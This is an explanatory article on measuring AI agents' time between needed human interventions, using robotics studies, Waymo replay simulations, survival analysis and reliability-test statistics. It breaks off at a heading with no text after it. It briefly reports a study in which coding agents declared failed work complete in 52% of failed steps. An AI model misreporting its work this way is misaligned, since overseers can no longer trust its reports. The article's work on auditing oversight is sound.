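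Robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since its user last paid attention to it. They define neglect time as the time at which effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. One way to measure it is to put the robot in a random place with a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. Another is to watch real users and measure the time until effectiveness falls below the minimum or the user gives a new instruction, whichever comes first. The second method's result also depends on users' trust, since people who distrust a robot step in much sooner.

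*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used software, rather than the user's judgment, to set how long a robot went without attention. Forty students steered simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a random 5 to 60 seconds, depending on the type of control, while they steered a second robot or did arithmetic. The researchers measured performance as the robot's speed towards its goal divided by its top speed.

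After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints were at about 40% of capacity. Robots that needed a joystick or instructions for each junction were at or close to zero. If 40% is the minimum acceptable level, the waypoint robots have a neglect time of about 30 seconds, and a lower minimum would make it longer.

An evaluator could run the same experiment on software agents, keeping supervisors away for random periods and scoring the work when they return. This would measure what happens without help and remove the effect of the supervisors' trust in the agent. The experiment would have to take place where failures do no damage.

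A threshold on current quality can still miss the moment when help was needed. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that quickly approaches its target while driving into a cul-de-sac. Users often noticed this kind of trouble before it showed up in the robot's own measure. Similarly, a coding agent can keep passing tests while building on the wrong database. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that simply slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time.

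The "autonomy time" in *Minimal Oversight* applies a threshold to chains of AI agents. It is a first-passage time, meaning the time at which a randomly moving quantity first reaches a given level. The paper writes the change in quality q over a short time dt as

dq = −μ dt + ν dW

where μ is the rate of downward drift, ν the size of the random jitter and dW a random step with mean zero. The starting margin, which the formula for the expected time divides by μ, is the best quality the chain can reach, less the required minimum and an allowance for the complexity of the workflow. In a partly reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, these were 0.86, 0.75 and 0.046, which leaves 0.064. With a drift of 0.012 per time unit, the autonomy time is about 5.3 units.

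Jitter doesn't affect this mean, although it spreads out the individual times. Without drift, the mean becomes infinite, because in some runs quality rises a long way before it falls back. Real quality scores have a ceiling, so this is partly an artefact of the model. The median stays finite and grows with the square of the margin, so doubling the margin quadruples it. The evidence for the model comes from simulations built on its own assumptions, and even in those simulations the formula overestimated autonomy times by about 20%.

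The paper's more useful warning is about where to measure quality. If a corrector catches a share c of an agent's errors, then

quality after correction = r + (1 − r) × c

where r is the share of the agent's outputs that were right before correction. In the software workflow, the code-reviewing agent had a quality of 0.62 before correction and 0.90 after it. Against a minimum of 0.75, it would pass comfortably if the evaluator looked only at the corrected work, even though it was already failing without help. The paper calls this masking. An evaluator who applies a threshold therefore needs a sample of work that nobody has corrected.

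### Asking experts

Experts can read a transcript and mark where someone should have stepped in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) tested whether they mark the same places. Three trained annotators independently read a 56-action run in which Claude fixed a bug in Astropy, an astronomy software library. For each action, they could recommend that the agent pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it didn't understand. All three had the same instructions to treat intervention as the exception.

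The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. There was no action that all three flagged, and only six that two of them did. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The observed disagreement was 0.274 and the expected disagreement 0.287, so alpha was only 0.047, even though the calculation ignored which type of intervention each annotator chose. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Modgil measured agreement between pairs of annotators with Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, which ranged from −0.181 to 0.349.

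If time is counted in actions, the three annotators' flags would give means of 7, 9.3 and 3.7 actions between interventions for the same run. The agent fixed the bug without human help, so none of the 29 flags marked an intervention that was necessary to prevent failure. The annotators were marking places where advice might have been useful, which is a much vaguer criterion.

Automatic detectors did no better. One kind modelled the agent's "frustration" and flagged a need for intervention when it exceeded a fixed level. Across five runs, it flagged 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovery, but later published a correction explaining that the software never let the frustration decay and had no way to register recovery. The correction doesn't affect the annotators' results.

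Modgil also asked language models to judge each action and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that were correct with the share of the annotator's flags that it found, and has a maximum of 1. The small GPT-5.4-mini never flagged an action for intervention. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored between 0.09 and 0.22 when they matched any of the annotator's flags, although the paper's abstract gives a range of about 0.17 to 0.40. Repeating one Claude test with identical settings changed the score from 0.545 to 0.222. All these scores use one annotator's labels, so they mostly measure how closely a model's judgments match that person's.

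This is very thin evidence, since all the agreement figures come from a single run. One annotator also marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification on the first attempt, so Modgil discarded that attempt and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions. A larger study with better instructions might find much more agreement. Until there is one, evaluators who rely on experts should use several and publish how often they agree.

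*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) has a more careful definition and far more data, with 6,923 labelled decision points from coding agents. Each label applies to the moment just before the agent carries out a proposed action. Under the labelling rules, an error doesn't call for intervention if the agent is already recovering from it. This comes closer to identifying necessary interventions, but each label still depends on someone's opinion about what would have happened next.

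### Replaying the run without the human

Developers of self-driving cars can test that opinion by simulation. In its 2015 report to California's regulators, Google listed 69 events in which test drivers took control for safety reasons. Fortune (2016) reported that Google ran these events through its simulator and found that the car would have made contact with another object in 13 of them. Google's software would have been at fault in ten of these, and another driver's recklessness would have caused the other three.

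All 13 takeovers were necessary, since the driver had to prevent the contact regardless of who was to blame. They make up 19% of the 69 safety takeovers, so the distance between necessary takeovers was 5.3 times the distance between all safety takeovers. But contact is a narrow test of necessity. If a driver stopped the car from running an empty red light, the simulation would show no contact and the takeover would look unnecessary.

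*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, simulates what would have happened without a disengagement. Waymo gives its driving software the car's position and speed just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulates the next few seconds. It uses the software version that was in the car at the time, because a newer one may have been improved using lessons from the same event. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, Waymo also simulates how that person would have reacted. Otherwise it might predict a false collision, for example when the simulated car brakes for a pedestrian and the recorded car behind it doesn't.

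In 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, the simulations predicted 29 contacts, about one per 210,000 miles. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The two rates differ more than a thousandfold, largely because Waymo counts every exit from autonomous mode as a disengagement in this analysis, a broader definition than California's legal one. Waymo calls the simulations informative but not definitive, because another model of human reactions could give different results.

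Evaluators can sometimes run the same test on an agent that works in software without simulating the physical world. They save the agent's files, databases and conversation just before an intervention, restore them later, and let the agent continue without the human's input. *ReplayRCA* (2026) diagnoses failures with a closely related method. It repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each result is identical, byte for byte. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it also repeats the original action and lets the agent continue afresh from there, since an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

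Because luck affects whether a run succeeds, an intervention is necessary only with some probability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 replays without the human's correction and in 9 of 10 with it. The correction then prevents failure in about one run in five. An evaluator can add up these differences over all the interventions to estimate how many failures people prevented, instead of labeling each intervention "necessary" or "unnecessary".

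One replay is too few. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action and let the agent pick another. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs were already on quite different pages.

The restored state must also match the state of the original run at that point. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers should measure how faithfully a replay reproduces the original run, and find that several existing methods don't report this. Even the position in a stream of random numbers can matter, since restoring it brought all 24 of their cases into agreement with the live run.

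Work that involves the outside world is much harder to replay. Nobody can unsend an email, and a live website may have changed since the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes programming and arithmetic tasks to check whether a repair works, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict the outcome, so the result is again a matter of opinion. Evaluators could instead simulate the people and websites, as Waymo simulates other drivers, but Waymo has to predict only a few seconds, and an agent's run may go on for hours.

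### Failures that nobody caught

A replay starts from a recorded intervention, so it can remove unnecessary interventions from the count but cannot add ones that were needed and never made. Someone has to find those by examining stretches of work in which no human stepped in.

A bad outcome can occur even when nobody missed an intervention. Schwall and colleagues list 18 contacts that actually happened, and in 14 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A person at the wheel might have been unable to prevent these. An auditor of software agents likewise has to ask whether the work failed and whether a human watching could have saved it. If a run failed because the only copy of a file was already corrupt when the agent started, nobody missed an intervention.

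Suppose a company's agents work for 1,000 hours and its logs show 50 interventions, a mean of 20 hours between them. The company replays all 50 and finds that 20 were unnecessary, which raises the mean to 33 hours. It then checks a random 100 of the hours without a recorded intervention and finds four failures that someone should have prevented. At that rate, the full 1,000 hours would contain about 40 such failures, since nearly all of those hours had no recorded intervention.

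| What the company counts | Number | Mean time between them |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded interventions | 50 | 20 hours |
| Recorded interventions that were necessary | 30 | 33 hours |
| Necessary interventions, including about 40 missed | 70 | 14 hours |

If the company removed only the unnecessary interventions, it would publish a figure more than twice as high as the final one. Correcting only the errors that make an agent look worse is more misleading here than leaving the log uncorrected.

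The mean is also uncertain. Four failures in 100 hours are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence, so the mean could be between 8 and 24 hours. Checking 400 hours and finding 16 failures would narrow this range to between 11 and 19 hours. Errors in sorting the recorded interventions matter less. If 10 of the 50 were unnecessary instead of 20, the mean would be 12.5 hours, and if 30 were, it would be 16.7. The company would therefore do better to spend its next week checking more hours without recorded interventions than debating how to classify borderline interventions.

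Even if the audit found no failures in the 100 hours, much doubt would remain. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 hours, or 30 in total, which would make the mean 17 hours instead of 33.

The auditor also has to avoid counting a failure twice. If an agent corrupts a table at noon and an engineer repairs it at three, the failure falls in the quiet hours and the repair appears in the log, but together they count as one necessary intervention that came late. Auditing a random sample of quiet hours lets the company include hours when nobody was watching, because failures in those hours can then be counted. If the auditor misses half the failures in the sample, the agents will still look better than they are.

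## Estimating the time to a first intervention when many runs end without one

Most runs end without a necessary intervention because the agent finishes, the user closes the window or a time limit expires. The evaluator then has to decide what to infer from such a run about how long the agent can work alone. The ten runs below are few enough to work through by hand. We assume that every intervention in them was necessary, and we stop timing each run at its first one.

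| Length of run (hours) | How it ended |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Intervention |
| 1 | Finished |
| 1.5 | Intervention |
| 2 | Finished |
| 2.5 | Finished |
| 3 | Intervention |
| 4 | Finished |
| 5 | Finished |
| 6 | Intervention |
| 8 | Time limit |

### Three averages from the same log

The four interrupted runs lasted 2.75 hours on average. This average measures how long the agent ran before it needed help, counting only the runs in which it did. An agent that needed help in only four of 10,000 runs, at these same four times, would also score 2.75 hours.

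The average over all ten runs is 3.35 hours. This is the average length of a run, which depends mostly on the size of the tasks. Smaller tasks would lower it even if the agent never needed help.

Dividing 33.5 hours of exposure by 4 interventions gives 8.4 hours of running time per intervention. This is the only one of the three averages that credits the agent with the hours it worked without trouble. If the hazard is constant, 8.4 hours is also the average time the agent would work before needing help, given unlimited work. That estimate is an extrapolation, because no run in the log lasted that long.

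Four interventions are also very few. NIST gives a 95% confidence interval based on the chi-square distribution:

lower limit = 2T / χ²(0.975; 2r + 2)

upper limit = 2T / χ²(0.025; 2r)

Here T is the exposure, r is the number of interventions, and χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. With T = 33.5 and r = 4, the limits are 67/20.5 and 67/2.18, so the interval for the mean is 3.3 to 30.7 hours. The interval is exact when engineers test equipment for a fixed time and repair it after each failure, but it is approximate for runs that end at different times.

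With 50 interventions and the same mean, the interval would shrink to between 6.4 and 11.3 hours, but collecting them would take about 420 hours of running time. If the 33.5 hours had contained no interventions, there would be no upper limit, and the lower limit at 95% confidence would be 33.5/ln(20), or 11.2 hours.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival function without assuming a constant hazard. At each time an intervention occurs, the evaluator calculates the share of runs still going just before then that continued without an intervention. The product of these shares up to a given time is the estimated probability that a run lasts beyond that time without an intervention.

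| Time of intervention | Runs still going | Share that got past | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 hours | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 3 hours | 5 | 4/5 | 0.63 |
| 6 hours | 2 | 1/2 | 0.315 |

At 1.5 hours, eight runs are left because one has already had its intervention and another has finished without one. The finished run counts in the denominator until it ends. The curve is flat between interventions and first falls below one half at 6 hours, so the median time to a first intervention is 6 hours.

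An exponential distribution with a mean of 8.4 hours has a median of 5.8 hours, which is close to the curve's median of 6 hours only by luck. The curve's last step depends on two runs. If the run that needed help at 6 hours had finished without it, the curve would have stayed at 0.63, too high to give a median.

A safer summary is the restricted mean, which is the area under the curve up to the time limit. Here it is 5.1 hours, the average time free of intervention within an eight-hour window. Calculating it requires no guess about what happens after hour eight.

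### Finishing as a competing event

The Kaplan-Meier calculation treats the run that hit the time limit the same as the five that finished. The run that hit the limit still had work to do and might have needed help in its ninth hour. Finishing is a competing event, because a finished run has no work left that could require an intervention.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) uses a registry of 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease, to estimate how many develop a blood cancer. The Kaplan-Meier method censors both a patient who was alive without cancer at 509 months and one who died without it at 522 months, although only the first could still develop it.

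In the alternative that Satagopan and colleagues describe, the evaluator first estimates the share of runs that have not yet ended in either way. At each intervention, the evaluator then multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining runs that needed help at that point, and adds up the results. The sum is called the cumulative incidence, and the method the Aalen-Johansen estimator.

| Time of intervention | Share of runs still going just before | Fraction of those needing help | Cumulative incidence |
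|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 1.0 | 1/10 | 10% |
| 1.5 hours | 0.8 | 1/8 | 20% |
| 3 hours | 0.5 | 1/5 | 30% |
| 6 hours | 0.2 | 1/2 | 40% |

By hour six, 40% of runs have had an intervention, 50% have finished and 10% are still going. Counting the runs gives the same percentages because the only censored run lasted past hour six. If runs had been censored before then, the count would be wrong, but the two-step method would still work.

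One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 68.5%, far above 40%. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives a more extreme example, in which three of five patients with a hip replacement need a second operation and the other two die before they need one. Kaplan-Meier puts the risk of a second operation at 100%, although the true share is 60%.

A supervisor planning for tomorrow's batch of similar tasks needs the 40%. The 68.5% is a hypothetical figure, the Kaplan-Meier risk, which *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes as the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before". For an agent, this is the share of runs that would need help within six hours if no task could finish sooner, which is worth knowing before giving the agent longer tasks of the same kind. Engineers routinely estimate such hypothetical risks, and NIST advises them to study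 one type of failure at a time and treat failures of every other type as censored.

The hypothetical answer is right only if the finished runs would have faced the same risk of needing an intervention as the runs that kept going. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this assumption of independence untestable, since nobody can observe what would have happened after the competing event. The assumption is probably false for agents. Easy tasks tend to finish early, so the runs still going at hour six are mostly hard ones, and the end of the curve is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a long series of easy steps.

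*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends accounting for competing events when they are at least as common as the event of interest, or when they affect more than 10% of subjects. Agent logs will nearly always meet at least one of these conditions, since most runs end without an intervention.

The 40% depends on the tasks as well as the agent. The log has 4 interventions and 5 finishes in 33.5 hours. Under a constant-hazard model, where both rates stay constant, 4/(4 + 5), or 44%, of runs will eventually need help. If the tasks took twice as long, the finishing rate would halve and the share would rise to 4/(4 + 2.5), or 62%, but the running time per intervention would still be 8.4 hours. A company could therefore lower its share just by splitting jobs into smaller pieces, although its staff would have to intervene as often per running hour as before.

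### Runs that end because they are going badly

All of these estimates assume that a censored run was as likely to need an intervention later as the runs that continued. When this is false, the censoring is informative and the estimates are biased. *Survival Analysis Part IV* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a patient who drops out of a cancer trial, perhaps because of ill health, and who may therefore be closer to a relapse than those who stay. Similarly, a run that ends because the user gives up on a failing agent and closes the window may have been closer to needing an intervention than the runs that continued. Unless the log records why it stopped, the run looks like any other run without an intervention.

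Some evidence suggests that this happens. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions with coding agents and manually reviews the 50 with the lowest success ratings. Among the most common failures were sessions that the user cut off before the agent had produced anything useful. However, a language model assigned the ratings and may have marked these sessions down because they were cut short. Some of those users may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

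If the evaluator sets a time limit in advance and applies it to every run, estimates up to that limit remain valid. But the runs that reach it are disproportionately on hard tasks, so the log has the least data on the work most likely to need a person. Any mean that extends past the limit relies on data from the easier hours before it. Limits on tokens or money are worse, because an agent stuck in a loop may use up its budget quickly, and the limit then ends the run shortly before someone would have had to step in.

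Evaluators often don't record whether a run failed or ran out of budget. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not make this distinction and only ten clearly did. The audit counted evaluations that never mention the distinction as not making it, so some evaluators may have kept better records than they published. In the ten-run log, counting the eight-hour run as a failure would cut the mean from 8.4 to 6.7 hours.

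Bouke also found that 90 of the evaluations do not state whether the agent knew its budget. An agent that knows it has ten minutes left may hurry or give up, so a hazard estimated under one budget may not hold under another.

Clark and colleagues warn that informative censoring is hard to detect and that its effect is hard to assess. Their simplest suggestion is to recalculate the results under the best and worst assumptions about the doubtful cases. The runs at 4 and 5 hours would be doubtful cases if they appeared as finished only because the session closed and nobody knew why the users left.

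| Assumption about the two runs | Mean | Kaplan-Meier median | Share needing help by hour six |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would have reached the eight-hour limit without help | 10.1 hours | 6 hours | 40% |
| They ended for unrelated reasons, as in the log | 8.4 hours | 6 hours | 40% |
| They were abandoned failures | 5.6 hours | 4 hours | 60% |

In the worst case, the two doubtful runs out of ten both count as ending in an intervention. That makes six interventions in the same 33.5 hours and lowers the mean by a third, to 5.6 hours.

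When many runs have doubtful outcomes, the bounds can become too wide to use. *Characteristics linked to mortality risk among individuals with drug use disorders* followed 361 people in Japanese rehabilitation centres, of whom 14, or 3.9%, were known to have died. Counting every dropout as a death raised this to 30.5%. Much of the increase came at 32 months, when four centres withdrew from the study, and it is very unlikely that all their residents died then. A worst-case estimate from an agent log would jump in the same way if a large customer stopped sharing data. If evaluators knew when and why each run left the log, they could apply the worst case only to runs that might have failed.

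Even runs that finished may have needed an intervention. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own earlier code. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. Session length didn't help identify the failures either, since sessions that passed and sessions that failed lasted about equally long for the same step and model. If all five finished runs in the ten-run log hid a failure that a person should have prevented, the mean would be 33.5/9, or 3.7 hours. No survival method can correct for these hidden failures, so the evaluator has to audit the finished work.

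### Sampling runs in progress

An evaluator who checks which agents are running at three in the afternoon will find too many long runs. The chance of catching a run is proportional to its length, so the eight-hour run is 16 times as likely to turn up as the half-hour one. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The same thing happens in surveys that ask people how long they have been in their current occupation, and *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* gives the size of the error:

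mean length of runs in progress = mean length of all runs × (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the ten runs CV² is 0.46, so the runs in progress have a mean total length of 4.9 hours, compared with 3.35 hours for all runs. Also, only 33% of the runs in progress would end in an intervention, compared with 40% of all runs, because the interrupted runs account for only 11 of the 33.5 hours.

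The formula assumes that runs start at a steady rate, which *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* calls the stationarity assumption, but runs in offices don't start that way. If staff started all ten agents at nine in the morning and the evaluator checked at four in the afternoon, only the eight-hour run would still be going.

A dashboard that shows how long each agent has been running so far introduces a second error, in the opposite direction. On average, a run is halfway through when someone checks the dashboard, so if runs start at a steady rate, the dashboard would show an average of 2.4 hours for the ten-run example.

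It is best to select runs by start time and follow each one to its end. If the evaluator can only start observing runs partway through, each run should count toward exposure only from the point when it was first observed. A run found at hour two is not evidence that the first two hours are safe, because the evaluator would not have found it if it had ended earlier.

### Why the longest runs don't measure survival

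The 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Anthropic's study is a point on a survival curve for turn length. Because this curve combines every kind of ending into one event, it can't be used to estimate how often Claude needed help.

We can see how much this matters by adding 90 jobs to the ten-run log, each of which the agent finishes in six minutes without help.

| | Original ten runs | With 90 small jobs added |
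|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of run length | 6 hours | 6 minutes |
| Kaplan-Meier survival at 6 hours | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Exposure per intervention | 8.4 hours | 10.6 hours |
| Share of runs needing help by hour six | 40% | 4% |

When many small jobs are added to the workload, the percentile falls sharply even though the agent is no worse at any task. The Kaplan-Meier curve doesn't change, because every small job was shorter than the earliest time to intervention and so never entered the calculation. The share of runs needing help falls to a tenth of what it was, which is correct because most of the work is now trivial.

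An extreme percentile is a fair measure of how long the longest turns are. To estimate survival, Anthropic would have to combine each turn's length with the reason it ended, but it reports the two separately.

### Two survival studies of language models

Researchers have begun to apply survival analysis to language models, so far in settings much more controlled than an office. Bouke points out that studies of agents have modelled only one type of event. In both studies below, a run ends either at that event or at a limit fixed in advance, so there are no competing events before the limit. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is therefore the share of runs that failed.

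Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat one marshmallow, which ended the run, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps got two. Eating was the event, and runs in which the agent never ate were censored at step 20. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models, varying whether agents could see what others did, whether they had to question themselves before acting, and what age and level of craving the prompt told them to adopt.

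Averaged over the conditions, 17.6% of runs ended early, and more than a third of these ended at the very first step. The models differed in when they gave in:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a spike at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise near the end.

A single mean would hide these differences between groups of models, though the grouping is partly a matter of judgement. The paper puts Qwen3-235B with the flat models in one place and with the models that spike early in another.

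The assigned role made the largest difference. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. Requiring the agent to question itself before choosing raised the odds by about 10%, and seeing other agents' choices had no detectable effect. When the researchers removed the roles, almost every agent waited until the end. An agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows is arguably following instructions when it eats one, so the study is better evidence that survival methods work on agents than that these agents are unreliable. The models are now old, and Bogdanov and colleagues say the task is no substitute for testing in deployment.

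In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured how long a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure. They tested nine models on 700 exam-style questions and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was right. They followed that answer with up to eight prompts designed to change it, such as emotional appeals and false claims of expert opinion. The event was the first inconsistent answer, and conversations without one were censored after the eighth round. The dataset has 36,951 turns.

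The study compared several ways of predicting when a model would fail. A Cox model assumes that each factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every moment, while an accelerated failure time model assumes that each factor stretches or compresses the waiting time. The two kinds ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but the accelerated models had roughly half the prediction error (about 0.18 against 0.34). A sudden change of meaning from one prompt to the next greatly increased the risk, and its effect varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox assumption.

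The paper's most surprising finding is that accumulated change protects the model, but this is confounded by conversation length. Accumulated change is a running total, so a conversation that lasts eight rounds will usually have a higher total than one that fails in the second, whatever the cause. Clark and colleagues warn that a survival model can't validly include measurements taken after the start unless it updates them over time. The study's Cox model does update them and still shows a protective effect, so the finding may be partly real. The accelerated models provide only weak confirmation because they use summaries of each conversation. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed earliest, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which seems to conflict with the protective effect.

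Li and colleagues then turned the survival function into an alarm. For a conversation that has reached round t without an error, the chance of one in the next two rounds is

1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

and the alarm goes off when this exceeds a threshold. The same calculation works on the ten-run log, where a run that has got past 1.5 hours has a chance of 1 − 0.63/0.79, or 20%, of needing help by hour three. In 140 test conversations, the alarm went off before the error in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two rounds ahead, and went off needlessly in 19% of the other 52. A supervisor could use such an alarm to decide which of several agents to check first. The researchers tested it only on recorded conversations, however, so it remains unknown whether a person who responded to the alarm could have prevented the error.

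## Estimating and comparing rates of repeated interventions

A survival curve covers only the time to the first intervention, but an agent usually resumes work afterward and may need help again. Statisticians call events that can happen several times to the same unit recurrent events, and they model how many occur during a given amount of exposure. Engineers do the same for machines that they repair and return to use. NIST calls a system repairable if any action can restore it, including a change to its settings, so an agent that resumes after a correction qualifies.

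### The Poisson process

The simplest model is the homogeneous Poisson process. It assumes that interventions occur at a constant rate and that what happens in one hour has no effect on any other hour. If the mean time between interventions is m, the probability of exactly k interventions in T hours of exposure is

P(k) = (T/m)^k × exp(−T/m) / k!

and the average number is T/m. An agent with a mean of 20 hours needs two interventions in an average 40-hour week. By chance alone, it will need none in 14% of weeks and five or more in 5% of them. A manager who sees five interventions one week and none the next therefore has little evidence that the agent has improved.

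If the rate varies over time, analysts use a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which replaces the constant rate 1/m with an intensity λ(t). This is the rate of interventions at time t among all the agents at work, including those that have already needed help. The expected number of interventions between two times is the area under λ(t) between them, and the chance of having none is exp(−area). Analysts can measure t from the start of a run or from the day a company first deployed the agent, and the rate may change on either scale.

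The nonhomogeneous process also assumes that a correction leaves the intensity unchanged. The National Research Council calls such repairs "as bad as old" and considers this more realistic for a machine with many parts than the usual assumption that a repair makes it as good as new. Restarting an agent from a clean copy of its files is close to making it as good as new, while fixing one wrong entry in a half-broken database is closer to "as bad as old". If the intensity is constant, the two assumptions give the same result because a repair has no accumulated risk to remove.

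### When the mean is meaningful

Exposure divided by interventions always gives a correct average for the past, but using it as a forecast requires further assumptions. The National Research Council lists the standard ones: repairs restore the equipment fully, every unit has the same distribution of failure times, and that distribution is exponential, which implies constant operating conditions. It adds that no system has a single true mean time between failures, since reliability depends on how and where people use the system. For an agent, the mean is a reasonable forecast if the intervention rate shows no trend and the agent's version, tasks and supervision will stay roughly the same.

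Suppose a company's agents work 400 hours a month. They need 40 interventions in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The mean time between interventions over the whole period is 1,200/70, or about 17 hours, but the monthly means are 10, 20 and 40 hours. Someone deciding how many supervisors to hire for the fourth month would do better to start from 40 hours than from 17.

Engineers call a fall in the failure rate "reliability growth", and it usually happens because developers find and fix faults during testing. Pan and colleagues propose treating each update to an AI system as a repair and comparing the number of failures before and after it. By their standard, a change to the prompt, tools or permission policy counts as an update, as does a new model, and evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. An update can also make the system worse at things it used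 to do well, so the analyst can't assume the failure rate will fall.

Comparing intervention rates before and after an update takes a lot of data. Suppose agents need 30 interventions in the 600 hours before an update and 10 in the 300 hours after it. The mean time between interventions has risen by 50%, from 20 to 30 hours. If the update had no effect, each of the 40 interventions would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, because that period contains a third of the total hours. Ten or fewer would then fall there 17% of the time, so the data are quite compatible with no improvement.

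### A hundred hours from one-hour runs

If an agent does 1,000 one-hour runs and needs 10 interventions in total, its mean time between interventions is 100 hours, even though no run lasted longer than an hour.

This figure is useful to a company that will keep giving the agent one-hour jobs. If the agent works through a queue of them and starts each one afresh, someone will have to step in about once per 100 hours of work. Assuming a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the mean time between interventions is 54 to 209 hours.

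The 100-hour figure comes from adding up the first hours of a thousand runs, so it doesn't show that the agent can work for 100 hours, or even two, on one job. An agent that always lost track of its task in the second hour would produce the same log. The figure applies to longer runs only if the intervention rate stays constant throughout a run. Under that assumption, 90% of ten-hour runs would need no intervention, but the log contains no evidence about hours two to ten.

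Reliability engineers can add up test hours this way if the components don't age during the test. A constant intervention rate is a much stronger assumption for agents, because a long job builds up files, notes and half-finished decisions that a short one doesn't.

### Demonstrating a target with no interventions

A developer may want to show that the mean is at least 100 hours before the agent has needed any help. In a Poisson process, the chance of no interventions in T hours is exp(−T/m). If m is 100 hours, the chance of getting through 300 hours is exp(−3), or 5%, and if m is lower the chance is smaller still. After 300 hours without an intervention, the developer can therefore claim a mean of at least 100 hours with 95% confidence. In general,

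exposure needed = target × ln(1 / (1 − confidence))

which is 3.0 times the target at 95% confidence, 2.3 times at 90% and 4.6 times at 99%.

A planning guide from STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, describes a similar-sounding but weaker "three times rule", under which testers run the equipment for three times the required mean and allow one failure. For a 100-hour requirement this also means 300 hours, but the confidence is only 80%, because equipment with a mean of exactly 100 hours would have at most one failure 20% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence with one failure allowed takes 474 hours.

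A test that allows no interventions is the shortest, but it fails many good agents. The table shows tests of a 100-hour target at 95% confidence, and how often an agent with a true mean of 300 hours between interventions would pass each one.

| Interventions allowed | Hours needed | Chance that a 300-hour agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 37% |
| 1 | 474 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,051 | 86% |
| 10 | 1,696 | 97% |

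An agent three times as good as required fails the shortest test nearly two-thirds of the time. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same trade-off between the length of a test and the chance of passing it. They planned tests for self-driving cars, using Waymo's past disengagements to judge which failure rates were plausible. Under the plans they chose, cars that passed would have at most an 8.6% chance of being too unreliable. With no disengagements allowed, the cars had about a 25% chance of passing. Allowing 10 raised this to 64% but took 687 vehicle-days of testing, and allowing 21 raised it to 76% but took 1,302.

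Zheng and colleagues also planned tests for rates that change during the test. With a constant rate, only the total exposure matters, so testing ten cars for 30 days is as good as testing one car for 300. With a changing rate, the planner has to set the number of cars and the length of the test separately. Similarly, ten copies of an agent that each run for 30 hours provide 300 hours of exposure, but no evidence about the rate after the first 30 hours of a run.

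The developer must also have someone watch the agent throughout the test and must fix the test's length in advance. An agent with a true mean of 80 hours between interventions will eventually run for 300 hours without one, after about 3,300 hours on average. A developer who waits for such a stretch and reports only that will pass an agent that should fail.

### RAND's calculation for car fatalities

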